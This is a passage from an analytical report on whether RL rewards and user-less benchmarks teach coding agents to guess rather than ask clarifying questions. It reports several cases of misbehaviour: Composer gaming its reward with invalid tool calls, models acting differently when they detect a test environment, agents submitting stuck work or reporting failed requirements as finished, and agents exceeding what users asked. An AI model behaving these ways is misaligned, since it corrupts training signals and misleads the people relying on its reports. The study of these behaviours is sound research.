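Other open collections soon outgrew SWE-Gym. *R2E-Gym* (2025) has more than 8,100 problems. *SWE-smith* (2025) generates bug-fixing tasks from existing code, and *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports generating 50,000 tasks from 128 repositories. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) released more than 120,000 additional tasks, with problem statements generated from pull request descriptions. *SWE-Master* (2026) combines SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and the original SWE-rebench, with about 13,000 container images.

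Companies train their own models this way too. The table draws on five technical reports from 2026: Zhipu AI's *GLM-5*, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

| Report | Coding tasks | Reward | Harness | User who answers questions |
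|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | Over 10,000 | Based on fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests | Not named | None described |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Over 100,000 | Based on unit tests | Not named | None described |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | About 800,000 generated | Completing the task, minus penalties | mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code and others, for collecting transcripts | None described |
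| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* | Over 100,000 | Full core score only if all tests pass, plus partial credit and penalties | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, OpenHands | None described |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Not given | Correctness, brevity and good engineering, plus rewards for communication | Cursor's own | None described |

The task counts aren't directly comparable. The Qwen Team generated about 800,000 tasks but doesn't say how many it used for reinforcement learning.

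Several of these teams also remove unclear tasks. The KwaiKAT Team rewrites each description, taking the expected behaviour mainly from the tests, and then discards descriptions that are still ambiguous or underspecified. The Qwen Team has an agent find and remove ambiguous tasks. After this filtering, the model rarely meets a task on which asking would be the right decision. This makes the training fairer, but it also means the model practises on instructions far more complete than the one-line requests that Kim and colleagues collected from developers.

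### Eight attempts at the parser task

A common way to learn from these rewards is to let the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts with one another. In *GLM-5*, the update for coding tasks uses the difference between an attempt's reward and the mean reward of its group. This difference is the attempt's *advantage*:

advantage of attempt *i* = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*ₖ)

The update makes the text the model wrote in that attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

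Suppose the model attempts the parser task eight times in a harness that ends the run when the model asks a question. In two attempts, it asks whether the parser should return None or raise an error. In the other six, it guesses, and three of those attempts pass. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375.

| What the model did | Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed and passed | 3 | 1 | +0.625 |
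| Guessed and failed | 3 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Asked | 2 | 0 | −0.375 |

The six guesses, three of which succeed, have an average advantage of (3 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.375) / 6 = +0.125, while each question has an advantage of −0.375. The update therefore makes asking less likely, even though no rule forbids it. A question gets the same advantage as a broken parser, but guesses sometimes succeed, whereas questions never do, like the abstentions in Observation 1.

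Let *a* be the share of attempts that ask and *p* the pass rate of the guesses. Asking then has an advantage of −(1 − *a*)*p*, and guessing has an average advantage of +*ap*. The pressure against asking is therefore strongest on tasks that the model usually solves. For example, if a quarter of attempts ask and 90% of guesses pass, each attempt that asks has an advantage of −0.675. This pressure is often useful, because a model that can solve a task alone rarely needs to ask about it. If no guess passes, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the attempts.

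The harmful lessons come from tasks that are unclear enough to deserve a question but easy enough to guess. Developers' difficulty filters tend to keep these tasks. The Qwen Team drops tasks that are too easy for its model and failures that look like noise. *SWE-Universe* (2026), which uses a pass-or-fail result directly as the training reward, removes tasks that are too easy or too hard. With a pass rate near 50%, the parser task looks like ideal training material, because the filter doesn't distinguish difficult tasks from ambiguous ones.

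Training can only discourage questions that the model asks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that models almost never asked anything unless the prompt told them to. If the model guesses in all eight attempts, the update has no questions to penalize, but it also has no evidence of how much an answer would have helped. For many models, the format may therefore preserve a habit of guessing rather than create it.

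The numbers also depend on the training method. The KwaiKAT Team compares results with the predictions of a second model, called a critic, instead of a group mean. It also gives failed attempts some credit for finding the relevant files and for passing some of the tests. An agent that finds the parser, changes nothing and asks its question would probably earn part of this credit, since the old code still passes the pass-to-pass tests. It could even do better than an agent whose guess breaks something, but it would still miss the core score, which carries the most weight.

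### When a canned reply keeps the run going

The penalty is much smaller if the harness answers a question with a canned reply or an error message and lets the agent continue. Suppose guessing passes 50% of the time and the steps used to ask a question lower that to 48%. If two of eight attempts ask before guessing and the other six guess immediately, the expected mean pass rate is 49.5%. Asking first then has an expected advantage of −0.015, and guessing immediately has an expected advantage of +0.005.

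The pressure against asking is 25 times weaker than when the question ends the run, and random variation mostly obscures it. In a single group, the two attempts that asked might both pass or both fail by chance. By a rough calculation, it would take about 1,700 groups like this one to distinguish a difference of two percentage points from chance. Training on 100,000 tasks could supply that many groups, but only if enough of them prompt questions.

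Penalties for badly formatted commands could further discourage clarifying questions. The Qwen Team checks the format of the model's tool calls at every step and penalises the text of invalid ones. If the check treats a reply without a command as invalid, as mini-SWE-agent does, the update will discourage the question even when the attempt later passes. The check is meant to stop the model from learning malformed commands, and the Qwen Team doesn't say how it treats a reply that contains only a question.

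### Fine-tuning on successful transcripts

Many developers also collect transcripts, the complete records of an agent's attempts, and train the model to imitate the successful ones. This step often comes before reinforcement learning, and it can remove clarifying questions without penalising them.

In the eight-attempt example, two attempts contain a question. The three that pass do not, so the transcripts the model is trained to imitate contain no questions. If questions received a canned reply and half the attempts that asked went on to pass, one of the four successful transcripts would contain a question, the same share as among all eight attempts.

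Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 491 successful transcripts, which they collected from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and it submitted fewer empty patches, which count as abstentions. Before training, most of the empty patches probably came from the model getting stuck rather than choosing to abstain, since it repeated the same action over and over in 29.4% of the tasks. The drop in empty patches is therefore weak evidence that the training taught the model to guess.

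The Qwen Team applies stricter filters. It removes transcripts that fail the task, contain malformed tool calls or lack a signal that the agent has finished. A run that ends with a question would usually lack that signal, so the filter would remove it even if the code passed. The transcripts come from a teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. The Qwen 3 Coder model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested never asked a question when asking was optional. If the teacher behaved the same way here, the transcripts contained no questions to filter out.

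The KwaiKAT Team also recovers some failed attempts by giving the agent hints about what to inspect or verify. The hints raise the pass rate from zero to roughly 20% on tasks the agent had never solved. The team then produces a new transcript that reaches the same patch without the hint, and checks that no trace of the hint remains. The agent learns a useful habit from this transcript if the hint pointed to a file it could have found itself. But if the hint helped it choose between returning None and raising an error, the transcript would show it making the right choice for no visible reason. This is probably uncommon, because the team's hints don't reveal solutions.

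Its other filters go beyond the tests and score each transcript on qualities such as exploration, faithfulness to the specification, verification and honesty. The list doesn't include recognising that a description allows two readings, although a team that already scores honesty could easily add it.

### Step limits and length penalties

Limits on the length of a run give an agent another reason not to ask questions, but only when it has almost run out of turns. *SWE-Universe* allows 200 turns in training, so one question uses half a percent of them. The Qwen Team lowers the reward when an attempt exceeds its maximum length.

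A length penalty applies to every attempt. Cursor Research Team subtracts the following amount from the reward:

*C*(*x*) = [(1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1] / [*k*(1 − *q*)]

Here *x* combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in the attempt, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises quickly at first, then more slowly, so that the model is quick on easy requests and can still work for a long time on hard ones. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, for example, lengthening an attempt from *x* = 3 to *x* = 4 adds 0.47 to the penalty, before any scaling, while lengthening it from 99 to 100 adds only 0.10. A question therefore adds the most to the penalty on a small task. A real user's answer might shorten the work by keeping the agent from building the wrong version, but an unanswered question only adds length.

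A tiny penalty can have a large effect if the training method rescales it. *GLM-5* divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group when training on reasoning problems. Suppose all eight attempts at a task pass, but the two that asked a question lose 0.01 for the extra length. Their advantage is −0.0075 before the division and −1.73 after it. In the parser example, a failed attempt would get −0.77 after the same division. So a passing attempt that was one turn longer would be penalized more than twice as much as that failed one. Cursor Research Team omits the division because it greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. *GLM-5*'s formula for coding tasks also omits it.

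### A reward that taught a model to ask

Cursor has also seen the opposite problem. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users, with a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor changed the reward.

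Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1 and a question earns 0. With a 45% chance of success on the parser, guessing has an expected score of 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so asking scores higher. As with the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues, a needless question scores the same as a good one. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed.

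This is the clearest evidence that training rewards can change how often a coding model asks clarifying questions, though it comes from a company's account of its own product and includes no count of the questions. The change was in the opposite direction from the eight-attempt example, but it had the same cause, which is that training moves the model towards whichever response has the higher expected reward.

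According to the same account, Cursor used to discard training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't count against it. Discarding every attempt that ends in a question would remove the unfair penalty for asking, but the model could then learn to ask questions on hard tasks just to avoid being penalized for failure.

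### Training environments with a user

A more direct solution is to include a user in the environment who can answer questions. Live people would be far too slow. With eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks and one five-minute answer per attempt, answering would take 32 years of full-time work. The cheapest reliable simulator in Jain and Sandhu's comparison would cost about $14,000. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise notes that simulated users make this kind of training feasible without a person in every interaction.

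Researchers have built such environments, but mostly outside software engineering. *Learning to Clarify* describes UserRL, which trains assistants in conversations with simulated users on tasks such as planning a trip or solving a puzzle. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for asking the right clarifying questions at the right time in goal-oriented dialogues. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains models to play the user, compares several methods across eight environments, including Travel, Persuade and Search. With GPT-5.6 as the user, UserRL raised the untrained model's score from 6.59 to 13.79 on Travel and from 3.03 to 12.73 on Tau. Simulated users can also make the reward inaccurate. Claude Opus refused to play the user in the persuasion environment, so the agent got zeros unrelated to its ability.

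For coding, *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to ask questions using issues from SWE-Gym Raw, the 64,689 candidate tasks that Pan and colleagues collected. In tests on other repositories, where a simulated user took its answers from the full issue, the trained model solved 36.8% of the tasks, which was 88% of its success rate with complete issues. It asked 3.0 questions on average, while GPT-5 needed 5.1 for comparable results. Early in training, most of the model's attempts failed a check for redundant questions. The same GitHub issues can therefore be used to train a model to ask questions, provided the reward gives credit for good ones.

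Such environments seem to be rare in large-scale training for coding. None of the five company reports in the table describes a user who answers questions during a coding task. The Qwen Team uses what it calls a user simulator when selecting data for fine-tuning, but the simulator tests the assistant's finished code and gives feedback on it. The assistant can't consult it beforehand.

One reason, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and a model that imitates users always introduces some error. Simulating a user is even harder for synthetic tasks, because nobody ever wanted the result. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of them, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it, with the program's tests as the reward. If the model asks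 how the feature should handle damaged files, there is no real user to consult, so a simulated user would have to take its answer from the deleted code or the tests.

### Conversation data and learned context

These coding tasks are one part of a model's training, and the other parts may teach it to ask clarifying questions. *GLM-5* describes fine-tuning on multi-turn conversations as well as coding transcripts. A more general stage follows the reinforcement learning for coding. It rewards responses that meet the user's intent and uses human-written answers as examples of style. Zhipu AI found that each stage can weaken skills from earlier ones, so the company ends training with a stage designed to recover them. If the model learned to ask questions in conversation and lost some of that skill during coding practice, the last stage might restore it.

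Preference data doesn't necessarily favour questions, though. The Qwen Team has a judging model compare several candidate responses to each request. The team reports that one result was more "proactive engagement", which includes anticipating what users will need next and "driving task completion". A judge with those priorities may prefer a finished parser to a question about it. Cursor Research Team accounts for the problem more directly by rewarding good communication during training and separately evaluating how the model handles ambiguous prompts.

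A model might also learn that questions are useless only when nobody is there to answer, so it could guess in training and still ask a customer for clarification. Some evidence suggests that models can make this kind of distinction. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in each. The Qwen Team also found that what a model learned from transcripts in one harness carried over only partly to others.

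But developers work hard to remove such differences, because they want skills from training to carry over to the product. Cursor Research Team trains Composer 2 in the harness that its customers use. The KwaiKAT Team varies tool names, prompts and the harness itself, so that the model learns to solve tasks in general rather than in one particular set-up. If nobody answers questions in any of these versions, the model has little basis for associating the lack of answers with a particular harness. It would need another sign that a user is present, such as a sentence in the system prompt or an earlier reply in the conversation.

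### What laboratories disclose

The most detailed accounts of this training come from Chinese companies and Cursor. *SWE-RM* (2025) names Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M1 as models whose developers used the results of running code as a training reward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their coding models, so it is unclear whether the eight-attempt example resembles what they do.

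Even the detailed reports leave out the details that matter most for clarifying questions. Cursor Research Team breaks down its tasks by category but gives no total, and Cursor hasn't given the baseline for Composer 2.5's figure of 25 times. The KwaiKAT Team trains in Claude Code, which normally has a tool for asking the user questions. In its account of the training harnesses, the team doesn't say whether that tool was available or what it returned. A question could have led to an automatic refusal, a canned reply or the end of the run, and these would have very different effects on the model.

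Developers could use training logs to answer some of these questions. *CodeMidas* (2026) compares an agent's attempts from early and late in reinforcement learning. Reading and searching calls before the first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1, and different checks after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. The comparison does not report questions to the user, which a developer could count from the same kind of log.

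## Whether the format changes how deployed agents behave

The critics' argument also requires that deployed agents ask their users fewer questions than they would have if someone had answered questions during their testing and training.

Researchers have studied this by giving fully trained models someone to ask, and companies have counted the questions their products ask real users. Both methods can show how often a model asks, but they can't easily show why, because these models have been through several kinds of training and tuning, any of which could have shaped the habit.

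### HiL-Bench: tasks on which guessing fails

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), tests whether agents ask when they have to. It uses 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI also made, and 150 database tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns plain-language questions into SQL database queries. Human annotators removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, which produced 1,131 gaps. Of these, 42% are missing values, 36% are requests with several readings and 22% are contradictions. One missing value is close to the parser example, in that the description doesn't give the value a parser should fall back on when it fails.

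The agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`. Llama 3.3 70B compares each question with a list of the task's gaps and returns a stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". The agent usually has to start work before it can see what is missing. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and `ask_human`.

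Besides the pass rate, Elfeki and colleagues calculate a score for the questions themselves:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low for an agent that asks too few questions and for one that asks about everything. Suppose a task has five gaps and the agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

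The pass rates in the next table count a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
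| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 69.1% to 9.4% when it had to decide for itself what to ask, and that was the best result of the four. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures in places, including 12% for this best result.)

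The pass rates understate the quality of the agents' questions because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. The average task has 3.8 gaps. If an agent resolved each gap independently with a probability of 34.6%, it would resolve all of them in about 2% of attempts. Even at 80%, it would resolve all of them in only 43% of attempts. Recall is therefore the better measure here, and by that measure the models left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the software gaps open.

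Elfeki and colleagues also selected tasks on which guessing fails. They kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without `ask_human` and at least one model came close to 90% when given all the answers. The parser task would fail the first check, since a guess passes 45% of the time. HiL-Bench can therefore show what agents do when they need to ask a question, but not how often they need to in ordinary work.

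### What the failures suggest about the cause

Elfeki and colleagues argue that current benchmarks encourage this behaviour by rewarding confident autonomy. Their comparison of software and database tasks gives that claim only mixed support. If models learned the habit from training on software tasks without a user, it might show up most clearly on software. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did resolve far fewer gaps on software tasks than on database tasks, but both GPT models resolved more on software. Elfeki and colleagues also suggest that recall is low on software because the models know so much about common engineering practice that they always have a plausible guess.

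They also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem but did nothing about it. On database tasks, in 45% of its failures in one broad category, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

The 45% comes from runs without `ask_human`, in which the agent had nobody to tell, so it is weaker evidence of the habit critics describe than it appears. The change when the tool became available is more useful, and that was a drop of only about 5 percentage points. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often Claude was stuck overall. Still, better detection of gaps wouldn't help an agent that knows it is stuck, has someone to ask and submits anyway.

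### Training a model to use ask_human

In a further experiment, Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter open model, to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, and tested on 30 unseen tasks of each kind. Each question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of a run, the model also received a reward equal to the share of the task's gaps it had discovered.

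| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Database, Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% |
| Database, pass rate | 11% | 24% |
| Software, Ask-F1 | 4% | 21% |
| Software, pass rate | 1% | 7% |

The gains in pass rate amount to about four database tasks and two software tasks out of 30, which could be partly due to chance. The evidence that the questions improved is stronger, because 30 tasks contain over 100 gaps. Training on database tasks also improved the questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

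This experiment is evidence that rewards can change how well a model asks clarifying questions, and it agrees with Cursor's experience with Composer. It doesn't show that ordinary training makes a model ask less. Showing that would have required a second copy of Qwen3-32B, trained on the same tasks with nobody to answer its questions.

The reward also differs from adding a user to a coding task, because it gives credit for questions directly and has no term for passing the tests. Asking another question raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 25% chance of addressing an open gap. A customer might not want to answer four questions when only one is useful.

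### Search agents with and without a reminder

Tests on web search show how much a prompt can change the number of clarifying questions an agent asks. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese-language questions that an agent has to research in several steps. The questions contain 463 deliberate ambiguities, such as a description that fits several films. When the agent asks about one, Gemini 3 Flash, playing the user, supplies a clue.

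Each model worked under two prompts, a neutral one that didn't mention ambiguity and a guided one that told the agent to watch for it and to ask when necessary.

| Model | Questions per task, neutral | Questions per task, guided | Correct answers, neutral | Correct answers, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.84 | 1.40 | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.40 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
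| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 | 1.10 | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 14.6% |

Across the ten models with results under both prompts, the reminder raised the average number of questions per task from about 0.55 to 1.05. The models were unchanged, so this supports the view that a product's instructions strongly affect how readily an agent asks questions. The average share of correct answers rose much less, from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked nearly twice as many questions without answering more tasks correctly.

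The neutral results also qualify Vijayvargiya and colleagues' finding that older coding agents almost never asked questions unless the prompt told them to. Without a reminder, most of the search agents asked about one question for every two tasks. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast.

Tao and colleagues also recorded what agents did when they reached an ambiguous point. Agents that guessed immediately were right 56.5% of the time on average, compared with 51.9% for those that kept searching and then guessed, and 93.4% for those that searched and then asked. The values assumed for the parser task, 45% for a guess and 90% with an answer, are therefore in a realistic range, at least for this benchmark. But the agents chose when to ask, so the points where they asked may have been easier in other ways.

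The low figure for searching and then guessing is interesting because such an agent has often already seen several candidates. It has evidence that the description may be ambiguous, but it searches again instead of asking. Agents could learn this behavior from tasks in which searching sometimes helps and asking never does. They could equally be taking a sensible rule, to bother the user as little as possible, too far.

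### SWE-CoWork: asking as one part of the job

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark from November 2026 that tests newer models in a setting where talking to people is clearly part of the work. It consists of 101 programming assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts from a brief handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records. According to a German report, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the requirements for an average assignment are spread across six colleagues, and the agent has eight hours.

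GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. The two leaders each passed about 63% of the new tests, but an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

One experiment rules out a failure to ask as the main cause of the low completion rates. When GPT-6 Astra received all the requirements at the start, it passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed the same number of assignments. The assignments are very large, with reference solutions that add nearly 3,000 lines of code on average, so a single mistake can keep an otherwise finished assignment from counting as complete. The increase in tests passed is therefore a better estimate of how much the missing information hurt performance.

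The detailed records of Claude Opus 5.5 show several separate weaknesses:

- It usually put its first question about a piece of work to the right colleague (93% of the time), but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held.
- When a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up in 153 of 450 cases.
- Among failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent knew the requirement.
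- It reported 826 requirements as finished, and 255 of them failed their tests.

An agent in the habit of never asking questions wouldn't produce the first of these figures. Opus 5.5 asked the right people, in an environment that made the need to ask obvious. Its trouble was keeping track of the replies it was still waiting for, which a benchmark that gives a single instant answer to each question would hardly test.

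Cornelißen reports that, on average, DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't send a single message to a colleague and learned only about 2% of the requirements colleagues held. Yet the same model asked 0.64 questions per task on DiscoBench under the neutral prompt, so it evidently doesn't have a fixed tendency to ask. It may have learned to work silently on code and ask questions during search, or the two harnesses may have presented the option differently.

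GPT-5.6 Terra plays all the colleagues, and the detailed analysis covers only Claude Opus 5.5, so these findings may not hold for human colleagues or other models.

### How often Claude Code asks real users

Usage data avoids artificial gaps and simulated people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and reports that the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. This difference grows with task difficulty, and Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

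This counts against a strong version of the critics' claim. If years of tests without a user had left agents unable or unwilling to ask, Claude Code wouldn't stop as often as it does. But an agent can stop more often than users interrupt and still stop rarely, since new users interrupted in only about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%.

Anthropic also sorted the reasons for stopping, and not all of them are clarifying questions:

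| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | A clarifying question? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Often |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Usually not |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| To request passwords, tokens or access | 12% | No |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | No |

The last column is an interpretation of Anthropic's categories. On that reading, at most about half of the stops (35% + 13%) concern what the user wants. The question about None or an error would fall into one of these two groups.

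The reasons users gave for interrupting Claude Code hint at questions it should have asked. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. An agent could have asked for some of that information earlier, though the category also includes plain mistakes.

Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as plan mode may affect the numbers. Claude also did the sorting. Causes are harder to identify because Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. The data are therefore consistent with the format discouraging questions and this separate training offsetting the effect. They do show that a developer can have an agent that asks questions, whether or not the format discourages them.

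In the same study, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so changes in the model's training are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that users were trusting the agent with more ambitious work.

### Who decides when the agent has asked

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looks at decisions instead of stops. Across about 400,000 sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A classifier might treat whether the parser should return None as part of what the user wants or as a detail of the code, and in the second case Claude would usually have made the choice. The study also can't show whether users made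 their 70% of decisions unprompted or because the agent asked.

The data exclude non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. These sessions, in which no user can answer, most resemble benchmark runs.

Counting questions can also overstate how much influence users have. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. Where more than one answer was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If an agent offers "Return None (recommended)" and "Raise an error", many users may accept the recommendation without much thought. The log would then show a question and an answer, even though the outcome was nearly the same as if the agent had guessed.

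This matters less when the user has a firm requirement. For example, someone whose program must stop on damaged files will probably reject None even if the agent strongly recommends it.

### Fewer interruptions for reasons unrelated to benchmarks

Companies have their own reason to interrupt users less. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests and stop paying close attention after enough of them. Anthropic built a mode in which classifiers handle many of these decisions. Cursor has a similar feature and reports that only about 7% of chats using it lead to an interruption.

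These figures concern approval for risky steps, not clarifying questions. But a company that tries to reduce approval requests may easily reduce clarifying questions too, for example by instructing the agent to keep working unless something is dangerous. An agent with that instruction would ask fewer questions even without any influence from benchmarks.

Benchmarks could also affect products through prompts, without any change to the model. A developer might find that "keep going until the task is finished" raises the pass rate on tests without a user, then recommend that sentence to customers. Evaluations can shape the prompts customers receive, as when OpenAI tuned its starting prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex on internal evaluations for "bias for action". But a higher pass rate alone would not show that the benchmark made deployed agents ask fewer questions. The developer might have recommended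 the sentence anyway because customers like it, and the sentence might stop agents from giving up early without reducing their questions.

One sentence can change what a coding agent does. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code*, a Romanian news report, summarises a study called *Overeager Coding Agents*, which covered about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. When the researchers removed a sentence about obtaining the user's consent, the share of runs in which Claude Code did more than the user had requested rose from 0% to 17.1%. The model also had an effect, since changing it inside one product made a difference of up to 15.9 points.

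A second study in the same report comes closer to measuring failure to ask, which is different from doing more than requested. It gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 incomplete requests for work on servers and similar systems. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary set by the researchers. Playtech reports that warnings about the possible consequences didn't significantly reduce the agents' tendency to go ahead when the target was unclear. Such warnings make a mistake seem more serious, but they can't help an agent that hasn't noticed the request could refer to either of two servers.

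### Three explanations for the same findings

An agent may fail to ask clarifying questions because it learned from tests and training that asking is useless, because the product it runs in discourages questions, or because it doesn't notice that information is missing. The table pairs each explanation with the most directly relevant findings.

| Finding | Learned from a format without a user | Product instructions | Gap not noticed |
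|---|---|---|---|
| Models leave most software gaps in HiL-Bench open | Fits | Weak explanation, because the models ran in a research harness | Fits, especially for the GPT models |
| Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is stuck and submits | Fits | Weak explanation, for the same reason | Doesn't fit |
| A reminder nearly doubles questions on DiscoBench | Fits only if instructions can override the habit | Fits well | Fits in part, because the reminder also improved detection |
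| Claude Code asks more often than users interrupt | Counts against a strong effect | Fits | Neutral |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro asks during search but not in a simulated company | Fits if the habit is specific to coding | Possible, because the prompts differed | Possible |

Learning from the format could explain several of the findings, but in each of those rows another explanation also fits, if "product" includes the training companies do with customers in mind. For example, human raters who preferred finished work could have taught a model to submit when stuck, and the logs would look the same. The findings are more useful for limiting how strong any effect of the format could be. It must be weak enough that a sentence in a prompt, or some extra training, can overcome much of it.

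Comparing more models from different companies wouldn't help much, because the models differ in data, size, raters and products all at once. Separating the explanations requires experiments that change one of these factors and hold the others fixed.

### Training the same model with and without a user

The most direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same coding tasks for the same number of updates. Questions would get a canned reply in one group and an answer from a simulated user with stored facts in the other. Both groups would be rewarded only for passing hidden tests, with no bonus for asking questions, so they would differ only in whether questions got a real answer. Some tasks would be fully specified and others would leave out needed information, because an agent also has to learn when not to ask.

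The researchers would then test every copy on the same new tasks, with a user who answers questions, a neutral prompt and a harness that none of the copies had seen. They would count how many gaps in the tasks each copy asked about and how many needless questions it asked on fully specified tasks.

They would also have to test the original model. Without it, a difference between the two groups could mean either that training with a user teaches questions or that training without one removes them. Suppose the original model asks about 30% of the gaps:

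| Trained without answers | Trained with answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | The usual format removes questions, and a user teaches them |
| 30% | 60% | The usual format leaves the habit alone but misses a chance to improve it |
| 10% | 10% | Coding practice reduces questions whether or not anybody answers |
| 30% | 30% | Neither kind of training has a measurable effect |

The critics' claim about training predicts the first result. The second result would still be a reason to add users to training tasks, but it would mean that ordinary benchmarks and environments aren't making agents worse.

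The experiment needs a model that already asks questions, because training can't reduce the number asked by a model that never asks, like Qwen 3 Coder. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points around a rate of 50%, researchers would need about 400 gaps in each group. HiL-Bench's 30 test tasks of one kind contain roughly a quarter of that. Researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because two copies of a model can end up with different habits by chance.

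### Moving one model between harnesses

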